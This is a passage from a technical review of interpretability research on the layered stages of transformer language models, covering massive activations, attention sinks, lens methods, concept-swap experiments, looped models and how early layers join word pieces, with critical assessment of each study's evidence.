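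Even a collapse wouldn't show that transformers need massive activations, because the later layers of a trained model have adapted to them, as they have to everything else in the residual stream. A better test is to train models in which massive activations can't form.

### Training models without massive activations or sinks

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, varying one feature at a time. The table shows some of the results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

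| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each attention and MLP output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A function that squashes each entry separately, in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gates on the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

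The two normalisation changes greatly reduced massive activations but left the sinks in place. Training only on predictions with a long context made the massive activations ten times larger but greatly reduced the number of sinks. The gates removed nearly all of the massive activations and sinks. A gate multiplies part of a head's output by a factor calculated from the current vector, so it can switch the head off without a sink. None of these changes made the model's predictions worse.

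This is compatible with the ablation in Llama 3 8B. An ordinary transformer learns to make sinks out of massive activations, so removing them removes the sinks, whereas a model that can't form massive activations during training learns to make sinks in another way. But this means that massive activations aren't a general cause of the attention phases, and that a model can predict text equally well with hardly any sinks.

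Their purpose is also disputed. Sun and colleagues think sinks act as improvised gates that let a head ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that massive activations regulate the gradients at sink tokens during training, and describes a change to the model that suppresses the activations but not the sinks. If that is right, the activations may do little for the trained model, and the layers where they occur needn't coincide with a change in what the model does.

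GPT-OSS, an open-weight model family from OpenAI, gives each attention head a learned score that can absorb attention without belonging to any token, so the model shouldn't need the first token as a sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations, low entropy and sinks in the middle layers of the 20-billion-parameter version. The sinks appeared and disappeared from layer to layer, perhaps because the model alternates between layers that can attend to the whole text and layers restricted to nearby tokens.

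The researchers suggest that GPT-OSS still uses the first token to add a constant vector to a head's output, which the learned score can't do. This has some support from an earlier finding, summarised in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), that massive activations don't form in models whose attention has explicit learned bias parameters. But the gated models are a problem for the explanation, because their massive activations were nearly gone even though their gates can't add a constant vector either.

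*Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (Su, 2026) tested the three phases directly in models with about 450 million parameters. The standard model behaved as Mix-Compress-Refine predicts. In a model with gates, average attention to the first token fell from 0.258 to 0.009, and there was no clear compression valley. Perplexity improved slightly, from 14.79 to 14.64.

Yet the gated model still changed with depth. In every model Su trained, the average similarity between tokens rose in the early layers, dipped, rose again and fell in the last layer. Su treats the dip as the start of refinement. By that definition, refinement takes up about a third of the layers in the standard model and about two thirds in some redesigned ones, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues assign it 15 percent. The word "refinement" evidently refers to different things in the two papers, and neither definition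 is based on an experiment on what those layers do.

### Phases and tasks

The main evidence that the phases correspond to different kinds of work is how useful each layer's vectors are for various tasks. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues read next-token predictions with the logit lens, perplexity fell from over 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. In large enough models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed flat until 40 to 60 percent of depth and then rose sharply. The tuned lens gave much the same result.

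Linear probes trained on the same questions did best in the middle layers, at 25 to 75 percent of depth. On 32 embedding tasks, such as grouping similar texts or searching for related ones, the vectors themselves from the middle layers beat those from early and late layers by 10 to 20 percent. The researchers conclude that classification and search benefit from compression, while generating text requires the later expansion.

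The peak does fall within the compression phase, but that phase covers about two thirds of the model, so a peak in the middle would fall within it under almost any account. Lad and colleagues would expect the same peak simply because the middle layers have built useful features and haven't yet converted them into a prediction. The proposed mechanism is also doubtful, since the squared length that dominates the entropy belongs to a token that contains no information about the question.

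The readout results fit the phases less well. Multiple-choice accuracy starts to rise around the middle of the model, where massive activations and sinks continue as before. Lad and colleagues and Csordás and colleagues also place an important change there. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge the change and suggest that MLPs need time to process the compressed signal, but they don't count it as a phase boundary because they define the phases by massive activations. Massive activations therefore don't predict the depth at which the model's answers begin to emerge.

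### Models that loop their layers

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that run the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Some also have separate layers before and after the loop. The models are useful here because a few of them normalise the residual stream itself, which limits the length of its vectors.

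Blayney and colleagues used a mixing score to compare attention at different depths. They divided the entropy of each token's attention weights by $\log i$, the highest entropy possible at position $i$ (counting from 1), and averaged the results over all positions except the first. The score is 1 if every token spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens and 0 if each attends to only one.

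In most of the models, the mixing score went through a similar cycle in every loop, resembling the one an ordinary model goes through from its first layer to its last. Retrofitted Llama, which other researchers made by adding a loop to Llama 3.2 1B, had a correlation of 0.89 with the original. Parcae 770M, which was trained with a loop from the start, had a correlation of 0.81 with an unlooped version. Ouro 1.4B, which loops all 24 of its layers, had a correlation of 0.47 with Llama.

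Some repetition is unavoidable, because a layer with the same weights and nearly the same input must produce nearly the same attention pattern. Blayney and colleagues prove this for loops that settle into a steady cycle. Less predictably, small models trained from scratch fit a whole sequence of mixing stages into each loop, even when training rewarded only the output of the last loop. The sequence therefore doesn't need the full depth of the computation, and the model can repeat it.

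Huginn is the exception. It normalises the residual stream after every attention part and every MLP, and its stream never grows in the way that massive activations require. Its mixing score had a −0.24 correlation with that of Llama 3.2 1B, and its matrix entropy showed no recognisable stages. Since Huginn differs from Llama in many other ways, the comparison alone can't show that the lack of massive activations caused these differences.

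Blayney and colleagues therefore ablated the massive activations in Retrofitted Llama by zeroing the output of the second-layer MLP that creates them. The usual mixing stages disappeared. This supports their explanation, but not as firmly as it could, because they don't describe limiting the ablation to the first token, and zeroing an early MLP's output at every position could disturb attention in later layers for other reasons. Ablating the first token alone, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did, would remove this doubt.

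The researchers also used probes and the logit lens on school science questions to test what the layers were useful for. On these tests, the looped models broadly resembled ordinary ones, although they didn't all have a compression valley. In Ouro, which normalises the stream after each loop, the matrix entropy changed from one loop to the next and didn't follow Llama's. But probe accuracy still generally peaked in the middle of the block, and readout accuracy rose towards its end.

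Two results departed from this pattern. In Ouro's later loops, readout accuracy fell and then rose again, which suggests that the early layers convert a finished prediction back into a form that the middle layers can use. In Huginn, probe accuracy improved greatly over the first ten or so loops and then levelled off. Huginn improves its features by repeating the same four layers, without the attention phases that are supposed to organise this work.

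Attention phases and functional stages therefore don't always occur together. The middle layers can have the most useful features, and the late layers can give the best predictions, without a compression valley. Finding a valley also doesn't show which of these functions a layer performs. The phases and stages may still depend on each other within a particular trained model. A good way to check would be to repeat the probe and logit-lens tests on retrofitted Llama after the ablation that removes its mixing stages.

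## An abstract middle between input and output

Another way to divide a model is by what its vectors represent. On this view, early layers translate tokens into concepts, middle layers work on the concepts, and late layers translate the results back into tokens. The vectors for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and its French translation should then be similar in the middle layers and differ mainly near the input and output. Early evidence came from multilingual models. Later studies looked for concepts in the middle layers that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

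### Translation by way of English

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked in *Do Llamas Work in English?* which language Llama 2 uses internally, given that almost 90 percent of its training text was English. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" (flower) for the model to translate. The researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so the logit lens gives a probability for each version at every layer.

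In the 80-layer model, the readings at the last position went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Favoured version | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, nearly the maximum | Neither | About 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rises to 30% |

Token energy measures how closely a vector $h$ lines up with the vectors $u_v$ that the unembedding holds for each token:

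$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{v}\,\cos^2(h, u_v)}{\mathrm{mean}_{v,w}\,\cos^2(u_v, u_w)}$$

At 100 percent, $h$ is as well aligned with the token vectors as a typical token vector is.

Most of the middle vector points in directions that hardly affect the token scores. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model uses these directions for an abstract "concept space". They prefer this reading to the apparent one, that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese. On their reading, the concept of a flower would lie closer to the English token than to the Chinese one because the model saw so much English in training.

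The measurements fit both readings. The logit lens can only produce tokens, so even a language-neutral concept would show up as a word in some language. Low token energy shows that the vector carries much besides the next word, such as the context and the target language, but that could be true even if the word were English. The detour through English also seems to depend on the tokenizer. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese token rose together with the English one. In Russian, German and French, where 45 to 87 percent of the chosen words take several tokens, English came first.

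### Concepts that the model could put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic describe a band of layers that hold concepts a model could put into words, whether or not it does so. They found it with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and this one describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $t$ alters the final stream at the same position or a later one, $t'$. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer, which the lens applies before the unembedding:

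$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompts}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this lens is the same as the logit lens. For example, a middle layer might represent "spider" along one direction, which later layers usually convert into another direction that the unembedding maps to "spider". The matrix $J_l$ makes this conversion in one step. Because the average includes later positions, the lens also picks up words that the model might produce several tokens later. Each token's lens vector at layer $l$ is the matching row of $W_U J_l$.

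Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues measured 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100 by relative depth, which gives a resolution of about 4 points. Below a depth of about 38 percent, the readings were mostly noise. From there to about 92 percent, they were often concepts related to the task, and the same concept tended to persist over neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, the readings switched to the next token.

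One prompt shows how the middle layers differ from the last ones. The model had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. When the model was halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic", "nine" and "seven" at successively later layers, and finally the next piece of the word.

These concepts make up a small part of the stream in the middle layers. When the researchers approximated each vector by a positive combination of a few lens vectors, typically about 25, the combination never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance.

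### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses the concepts, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged them. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The intervention finds how much of each the stream contains, swaps the two amounts, and leaves everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

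Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which recovers the two amounts even though the vectors aren't perpendicular. The model normally outputs "8" when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, but after the swap it output "6". On 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate fact, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

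If the middle holds general concepts, the same swap should work in every task that uses the concept. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases. For example, exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across countries, months, animals and number words together, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and none of the 48 number swaps worked at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers differently, or the lens vectors for number words may not capture the directions it uses.

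A swap could also succeed because the vector for "spider" contains a little of "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. If so, swapping the answers themselves should work at the same depth, but Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the intermediate fact took effect about 17 percent earlier.

They also built vectors for the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each vector into a part that lens vectors could express, which held 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part gave the intended answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so on 28 percent. When they swapped the remainder but held the lens part at its original value, that fell to 6 percent. This is strong evidence that the lens finds directions that matter for these answers, because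 the concept vectors came from a different method.

In a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small", swapping the lens vectors for the English words "big" and "long" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". So the model uses directions that the lens labels with English words. This doesn't show that the directions are specific to English, since swapping language-neutral concepts whose nearest tokens are English words would have the same effect.

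### What the model loses without these concepts

Gurnee and colleagues next removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They left in place the vectors for tokens that the intact model was about to produce, so that the ablation wouldn't simply block the answer. Most next-token predictions in ordinary text changed little. But accuracy on the prompts with an unstated intermediate fact fell from nearly perfect to almost zero when the ablation covered the widest range of layers.

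| Little or no loss | Large loss |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Multi-step factual questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | Trivia questions answered freely (TriviaQA) |
| Judging sentiment | Analogies and simple ciphers |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation, summaries and sonnets |

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need these concepts. The TriviaQA result makes this doubtful. MMLU also tests recall, but it lists the possible answers. The ablation may therefore damage tasks in which the model has to produce an answer but not those in which it picks one from a list, which isn't quite the same as a division between reasoning and simple recall. Performance on grade-school maths problems fell much less when the model could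 write out its steps, as one would expect if the middle layers normally hold the intermediate results.

The researchers removed random directions as a control. This is a lenient control because removing a random direction usually takes away very little of a vector, while removing the ten most active lens vectors takes away more, since they were selected for being active. Removing equally large components that the lens can't express would test more directly whether the damage is specific to these concepts.

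A more selective experiment used passages in Spanish. After a swap of "Spanish" and "French", the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the language of the text in a form that the swap doesn't change. This counts against a simple version of the account in which everything passes through a shared set of concepts before the output.

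Some evidence also points to a division within the band. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that hint at something without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre to suggest France. They asked the model to name either the thing or something else of the same kind, and kept the 63 prompts on which it did both tasks correctly. Removing the lens vector for "France" at 75 to 92 percent of depth made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it at 38 to 54 percent left naming largely intact, but the model wrongly answered "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. Later layers in the band thus seem to carry the word the model is about to say, while earlier ones carry a concept that it can also use to rule a word out.

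### Whether the band belongs to the model or to the lens

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the band as the layers where the lens gives interpretable readings and edits have strong effects. Both criteria use directions that the lens supplies, so if the lens fails in early layers, the band will seem to start later than it does.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) gives a reason to expect such a failure. It shows that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer, stay roughly constant across positions and have consistent effects in different contexts. If strengthening a direction in layer 10 makes "Paris" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average derivative is zero and the lens shows nothing, however important the direction is in each context. Effects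 from early layers pass through more layers before the output, so they have more opportunities to vary in this way.

Ostrow's result also weakens the evidence from amplification. Within the band, MLPs amplify lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that the model broadcasts the concepts to many components. But a lens that favours directions that grow would tend to select strongly amplified ones anyway.

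Some of the change at the upper limit is also unavoidable, because at the end of the model $J_l$ approaches the identity matrix and the lens has to show the next token. Only the depth and abruptness of the change are findings about the model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they placed this limit somewhat after the fact, and that the lack of readable concepts in early layers could be due to either the model or the lens.

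They therefore looked for a change at the lower limit without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they ended with a blend of the embeddings of two countries, A and B, where $\alpha$ is the share of A. At each layer they measured how far the resulting vector $h_\alpha$ lay along the line from the vector for pure B to the vector for pure A:

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\|h_A - h_B\|^2}$$

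In early layers, $s$ rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about 38 percent of depth onward, $s$ stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped from one to the other at some threshold value of $\alpha$, so the model represented a single country. Near the threshold, that country was A in some sentences and B in others.

This supports a real change in the first half of the model, but it doesn't establish that the band starts at 38 percent of depth. The jump sharpened steadily over layers 21 to 42, so much of the change came before the band. Settling on one country could also be the last step in identifying the input, which Lad and colleagues assign to detokenization. A better test would build concept vectors without the lens and swap them at each layer, starting from the first. If a swap at 20 percent of depth already changed the answers about the capital, language and continent, the shared concept would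 exist well before the lens can detect it.

Inside the band, the lens has stronger independent support. In Opus 4.5, the lens showed the result of each step of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in order, with 21 reaching the top rank at about 71 percent of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 in the last layers. Activation patching found the same depths.

Anthropic released code for the lens, provided a demonstration on open-weight models and invited comments from outside experts. One team of reviewers computed the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts and reproduced several of the experiments. They accept that models store intermediate results in directions that many components share, but treat the lens as one approximate way of finding those directions. For instance, it misses concepts that have no single-token name. On some prompts in Qwen, swapping the answer worked about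 as well as swapping the intermediate fact, so the control for hidden answers is less clear in Qwen than in Claude.

The Qwen readings also included Chinese tokens when the input was English. After an ambiguous line of verse, the lens gave Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean", followed by "song" or "poem". This fits the idea that the tokens read from the middle layers reflect a model's vocabulary and training data, which would also explain why English is prominent in Llama 2. The finding is preliminary, and the team did not use these readings to test which language Qwen uses internally.

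Gurnee and colleagues compare the band to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

### Conceptualization, reasoning and textualization

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) develops the idea of an abstract middle into a three-stage account. Conceptualization layers encode the question, reasoning layers derive the answer, and textualization layers put it into words. The reasoning stage has an active part and sometimes an idle part that adds little.

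Their evidence comes from three sets of logic puzzles and GSM8K, each in five languages. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the vectors at the end of two prompts. When the prompts asked the same question in different languages, similarity rose, stayed high through the middle layers and fell near the end. When they asked different questions in the same language, similarity fell and then rose. The middle vectors thus depend more on the question and less on its language than the early and late ones do, as the account predicts. This comparison avoids the problems of the lenses because it doesn't require reading tokens from the middle layers. But it doesn't show that those layers reason, since any representation of a question's meaning would produce the same pattern.

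The researchers place the first boundary where the rise in similarity between languages begins to slow. The idle part consists of neighbouring layers whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.94, and textualization starts after it. Counting layers from 0, this gives:

| Stage | Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | Qwen2 7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | 0–1 | 0–2 |
| Active reasoning | 2–19 or 2–21 | 3–23 or 3–25 |
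| Idle reasoning | Up to 29 | 24–25 or none |
| Textualization | 30–31 | 26–27 |

These boundaries don't follow the similarity curves closely. Shao and colleagues give the values for every layer of Llama on one set of puzzles in English and Chinese. Similarity rises more slowly after layer 2, where it is 0.75, but still reaches 0.85 at layer 12. It then falls from 0.81 at layer 23 to 0.63 at layer 29 and 0.36 at layer 31. By Shao and colleagues' reasoning, this fall means the vectors are taking on the form of the output language, yet about 40 percent of it happens in layers they class as idle.

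Several layers can together change a vector substantially even if each one changes it only slightly. If each of eight layers outputs a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to its input, and the changes go in unrelated directions, the similarity between the first input and the last output is about $0.95^8$, or 0.66.

To see which stage matters most for a task, the researchers stored one stage's weights at lower precision and measured the loss of accuracy. In Llama, lowering the precision of the active reasoning layers caused the largest loss on all three sets of puzzles. But that stage has 18 or 20 layers and textualization has two, so the loss would probably be larger even if all layers mattered equally. Reducing the precision of the same number of layers in each stage would be a fairer comparison.

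The layer where active reasoning ends depends on the task, and Shao and colleagues suggest that harder tasks need more active layers. But the differences are small and go in opposite directions in the two models. For puzzles about putting objects in order, active reasoning ended two layers later than for the other puzzles in Llama, but two layers earlier in Qwen. The puzzles' difficulty for people can't explain both results. Difficulty might still explain them if different puzzles are hard for the two models, which one could check by comparing the layer where active reasoning ends with each model's accuracy on individual questions.

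## What the first layers do

In most accounts of stages, the first layers have a distinct function, but the accounts differ on what it is. In the four-stage account, these layers join the pieces of words and names, while in Mix-Compress-Refine they gather context from all the preceding text.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea that the first layers join tokens into words to Elhage and others, who in 2022 found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", a word their tokenizer split into "Libert" and "arian". Such a neuron distinguishes "Libertarian" from other words that end in "arian". But a few neurons can't show that the model processes most words this way, or that later layers depend on it.

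### Reading a word from its last piece

Attention only reaches backwards, so the vector at "Libert" can't encode that "arian" follows. If a model assembles the word, it has to do so at the last piece. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, therefore looked for whole words at that position in Llama 2 7B. They split words that normally form a single token, such as "cats", into two to five pieces and fed them to the model after 100 tokens of the original text. At each layer, they checked whether the whole word's input embedding was the one closest to the vector at the last piece. This works like a logit lens for the current word instead of the next one.

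Starting at layer 8, the whole word could be read from the vector with high accuracy. At layer 15, it was the closest match to the vector in more than 80 percent of cases. The rate then fell, possibly because the vector was turning into a prediction of the next token. When the researchers added typos, the model still matched about 40 percent of the misspelled words to the correct word.

Words that are always split into several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, copying the vector at the word's last token into a prompt to repeat the word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64 percent of cases. For about 23 percent of the words, no layer's vector led the model to write out the full word. This test is fairly lenient, because a vector that only stored a list of the tokens could also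 pass it.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht et al. (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to predict, from each vector, the token at its position and the ones just before it. At the last token of multi-token words and names such as "Star Wars", the accuracy of both predictions dropped sharply in the early layers. It didn't drop this way at the first token of a name. Feucht et al. conclude that the model overwrites the individual tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

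That is a natural reading, but a linear probe can also fail because the information is now in a different format. The probes were trained mostly on ordinary tokens, and the last token of a name may store information about neighbouring tokens differently. The drop in probe accuracy is also an unreliable way to identify words. When the researchers used it to find units in 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered less than 2 percent of the multi-token words, partly because they counted only sequences that occurred more than once. Of the sequences they recovered, 45 percent were words or names for Llama 2, but only 5 percent were for Llama 3.

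Kamoda and colleagues found signs of word-joining without running a model at all. They studied the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2, where each input is the sum of a token embedding $e$ and a position embedding $p$. A head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$, before the softmax, therefore splits into separate terms:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{p_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \dots$$

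Here $W$ is a matrix of the head's learned weights, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ come from the normalisation. The numerator of the first term depends only on the two tokens, so one can calculate it for every pair in the vocabulary. For the current token "iens", one head scored "sap" highest and "Al" second, as in "sapiens" and "Aliens".

The researchers then tested how well each head's scores pick out the tokens that often come before a given token in web text. The 12 heads ranged from 0.29 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One of the low-scoring heads mostly attends from each token to itself. The position-dependent terms favour nearby tokens, so the weights contain both preferences that joining words would require, one for common preceding tokens and one for nearby tokens.

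Frequent pairs aren't always parts of a word, however. The head that links "sap" to "iens" also links "Michael" to "Jackson", and a head that recorded common neighbours for a purpose other than joining word parts could score well too. Kamoda and colleagues point out that whole words need no joining, so something has to switch off the preference for nearby tokens, but their analysis doesn't explain what that is.

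### Changing how a word comes together

In a further experiment, Kaplan and colleagues disturbed the model while it processed a word, which none of the experiments above did. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and removed the MLP outputs at "ing" that their lens decoded as "eating". This affected only about 5 percent of the layers, but the share of words they could read from the stream fell from 85 to 18 percent. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

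The result is partly circular, since removing whatever the lens decodes as "eating" should make "eating" harder to decode. A second test avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. Llama 2 named the right capital for 95 percent of countries, and for 88 percent when the researchers split the country's name in two. Removing random MLP outputs lowered accuracy on the split names to 74 percent, and removing those that carried the country's name lowered it to 41 percent. The model therefore uses these outputs, but they might help it recall facts about any country, even when the name isn't split. Repeating the ablation on unsplit names would show how much of the drop is specific to joining split names.

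Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split single-token words in two and measured, near the end of Llama 2 7B, how similar the vector at the second piece was to the vector of the intact word. The cosine similarity was high for some splits, such as "po" + "or" (0.91), and much lower for others, such as "err" + "or" (0.48). For the most similar fifth of the words, the model predicted the same next token as for the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the least similar fifth.

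They then paired successful splits with failed ones that shared a piece, and copied single activations at the second piece from the successful run into the failed one. "Poor" and "error" share their second piece, so any difference at that position must come through attention. "Folder" and "food" share their first piece, so the difference lies mainly in how the model processes the second. The table shows how far the best patches moved the failed run towards the other word, as a share of the gap between the two runs.

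| Pair | Patching attention in the second layer | Patching the most effective MLP |
|---|---|---|
| "po" + "or" and "err" + "or" | 53% | 28% |
| "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od" | 1% | 53% |

Attention thus brings in information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second. Three attention heads together closed 39 percent of the gap in the first kind of pair. Patching the same layer's attention closed 51 percent of the gap for split words, but only 6 percent in a control with ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". This difference is the best evidence that early attention does more for pieces of words than record the previous token.

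In words split into two pieces, the vector at the last piece held most of the necessary information after the third layer, but Kaplan and colleagues could not reliably read whole words until layer 8. The two findings are compatible because a vector can contain enough information for later layers to complete the word before the vector resembles the word's embedding.

The evidence on MLPs is harder to reconcile. Busigin and Pinter found that removing any single MLP beyond the first four layers had almost no effect on their measure, whereas Kaplan and colleagues caused severe damage by removing a few selected MLP outputs. This may be because Kaplan and colleagues chose the layers separately for each word. If the important layer varies from word to word, averaging each layer's effect across words could hide its importance. Repeating Kaplan and colleagues' ablation with Busigin and Pinter's measure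 would test this.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all 12 models they examined, but at different depths. Models with rotary position embeddings, which give attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, needed five to ten. Other differences, such as size and number of layers, didn't separate the two groups. They suggest that models of the second kind first have to compute which tokens are adjacent, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, the end of the first stage depends on a design choice and won't fall at the same relative depth in every model.

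The method's main limitation is that it needs a single-token version of every word. It therefore leaves out rare words and names that are always split into several tokens, such as "Eiffel" in some tokenizers, though joining tokens probably matters most for these words.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a more extreme case, in which models received questions one character at a time. On easy school science questions, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, 2.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 36 points for Llama 3.2 3B. To see whether the models rebuilt the usual tokens, the researchers compared the vectors at each layer with the input embeddings. They counted a token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. At the best layer, the models recovered between 51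 and 97 percent of the tokens.

From a chosen layer onwards, they also either removed the direction of the recovered token from the vectors of its characters or prevented those characters from attending to one another. Both interventions greatly reduced accuracy when they began in early layers and did little when they began in late ones. The early layers must therefore be involved, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect, because an intervention that starts early also covers all the later layers.

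The number of tokens a model recovers doesn't explain how much accuracy it loses, at least across model families. Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama but lost far less accuracy. Timing may be part of the reason, because Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the others much later. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, models with stronger early recovery lost less accuracy.

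### Why deleting the first layer proves little

Lad and colleagues also cite the catastrophic effect of deleting the first layer as evidence for their four-stage account. Llama 2, however, first combines the pieces of a word in its second layer. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer. In Pythia, the first MLP receives only the current token, so it can't combine tokens.

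The damage may also come from the unfamiliar input that later layers receive. In Llama 3 8B, for example, those layers should lose their attention sinks even on text with no split words, because the massive activation arises in the first layer.

A more informative test would replace the layer's output for each token with its average output for that token over many texts. Later layers would then receive vectors fairly similar to their usual inputs, lacking only the information from the surrounding text. If this mainly impaired the model's handling of words split into several tokens, that would be evidence for detokenization.

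### Local and broad attention

Lad and colleagues describe early attention as local because the previous five tokens receive a larger share of attention in early layers than in later ones. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, however, describe early attention as broad. Their mixing score, the entropy of a head's attention weights averaged over all positions, stays above 0.7 in the early layers. Su also found high attention entropy in the early layers of a standard transformer.

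Attention entropy is easier to interpret when divided by its maximum, as Blayney and colleagues do. A token that attends evenly to $k$ of $T$ available tokens then scores $\log k/\log T$. Attending evenly to 8 of 512 tokens gives 0.33. A score of 0.7 corresponds to attending evenly to $512^{0.7}$, or about 79 tokens, far more than any word is split into.

The formula that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues print doesn't divide by $\log T$. Without that division, 0.7 would correspond to even attention to about two tokens, and there would be no disagreement. But Blayney and colleagues explain why perfectly even attention scores below 1, which implies that the original score does include the division. The first token can attend only to itself, and other early tokens can attend to only a few. In a text of 512 tokens, perfectly even attention would score 0.84, so 0.7 is high.

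Even so, the two findings don't contradict each other, because entropy ignores distance and the share of nearby attention ignores how the rest is spread. Here are three imaginary layers, measured at the last of 512 tokens:

| Attention in the layer | Share on the five nearest tokens | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Every head gives 40% to the five nearest tokens and spreads the rest evenly | 40% | 0.81 |
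| Four of ten heads attend only to the five nearest tokens, and six attend evenly to all | 41% | 0.70 |
| Every head gives 90% to the first token and spreads the rest evenly | 0.1% | 0.15 |

The first two layers are both local and broad by these measures. The third resembles a middle layer full of attention sinks and scores low on both. Attention therefore becomes less local and less broad when sinks appear. Lad and colleagues and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues may have described different aspects of the same change.

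The second layer in the table, where different heads do different things, fits what researchers know about individual heads. In GPT-2's first layer, some heads favour tokens that complete a word and others don't, and in Llama 2 a few heads do most of the joining of tokens into words. There is also evidence of broad attention in the first layer. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates attention output as a linear summary of the surrounding text, and uses that summary to find hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to the text's high-level properties. On this view, "detokenization" and "mixing" each describe only part of what the early layers do.

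One could use Pythia 410M or Pythia 6.9B, which both research groups studied, to test whether some early heads attend locally and others broadly, or whether each head does both. The test would measure, for every early head on the same texts, the share of attention that goes to nearby tokens and the entropy of the attention, leaving out attention to the first token so that sinks don't affect the result. If the heads specialize, they should form two clusters, one local and one broad, but if each head does both, they should form a single cluster with a large nearby share and high entropy.

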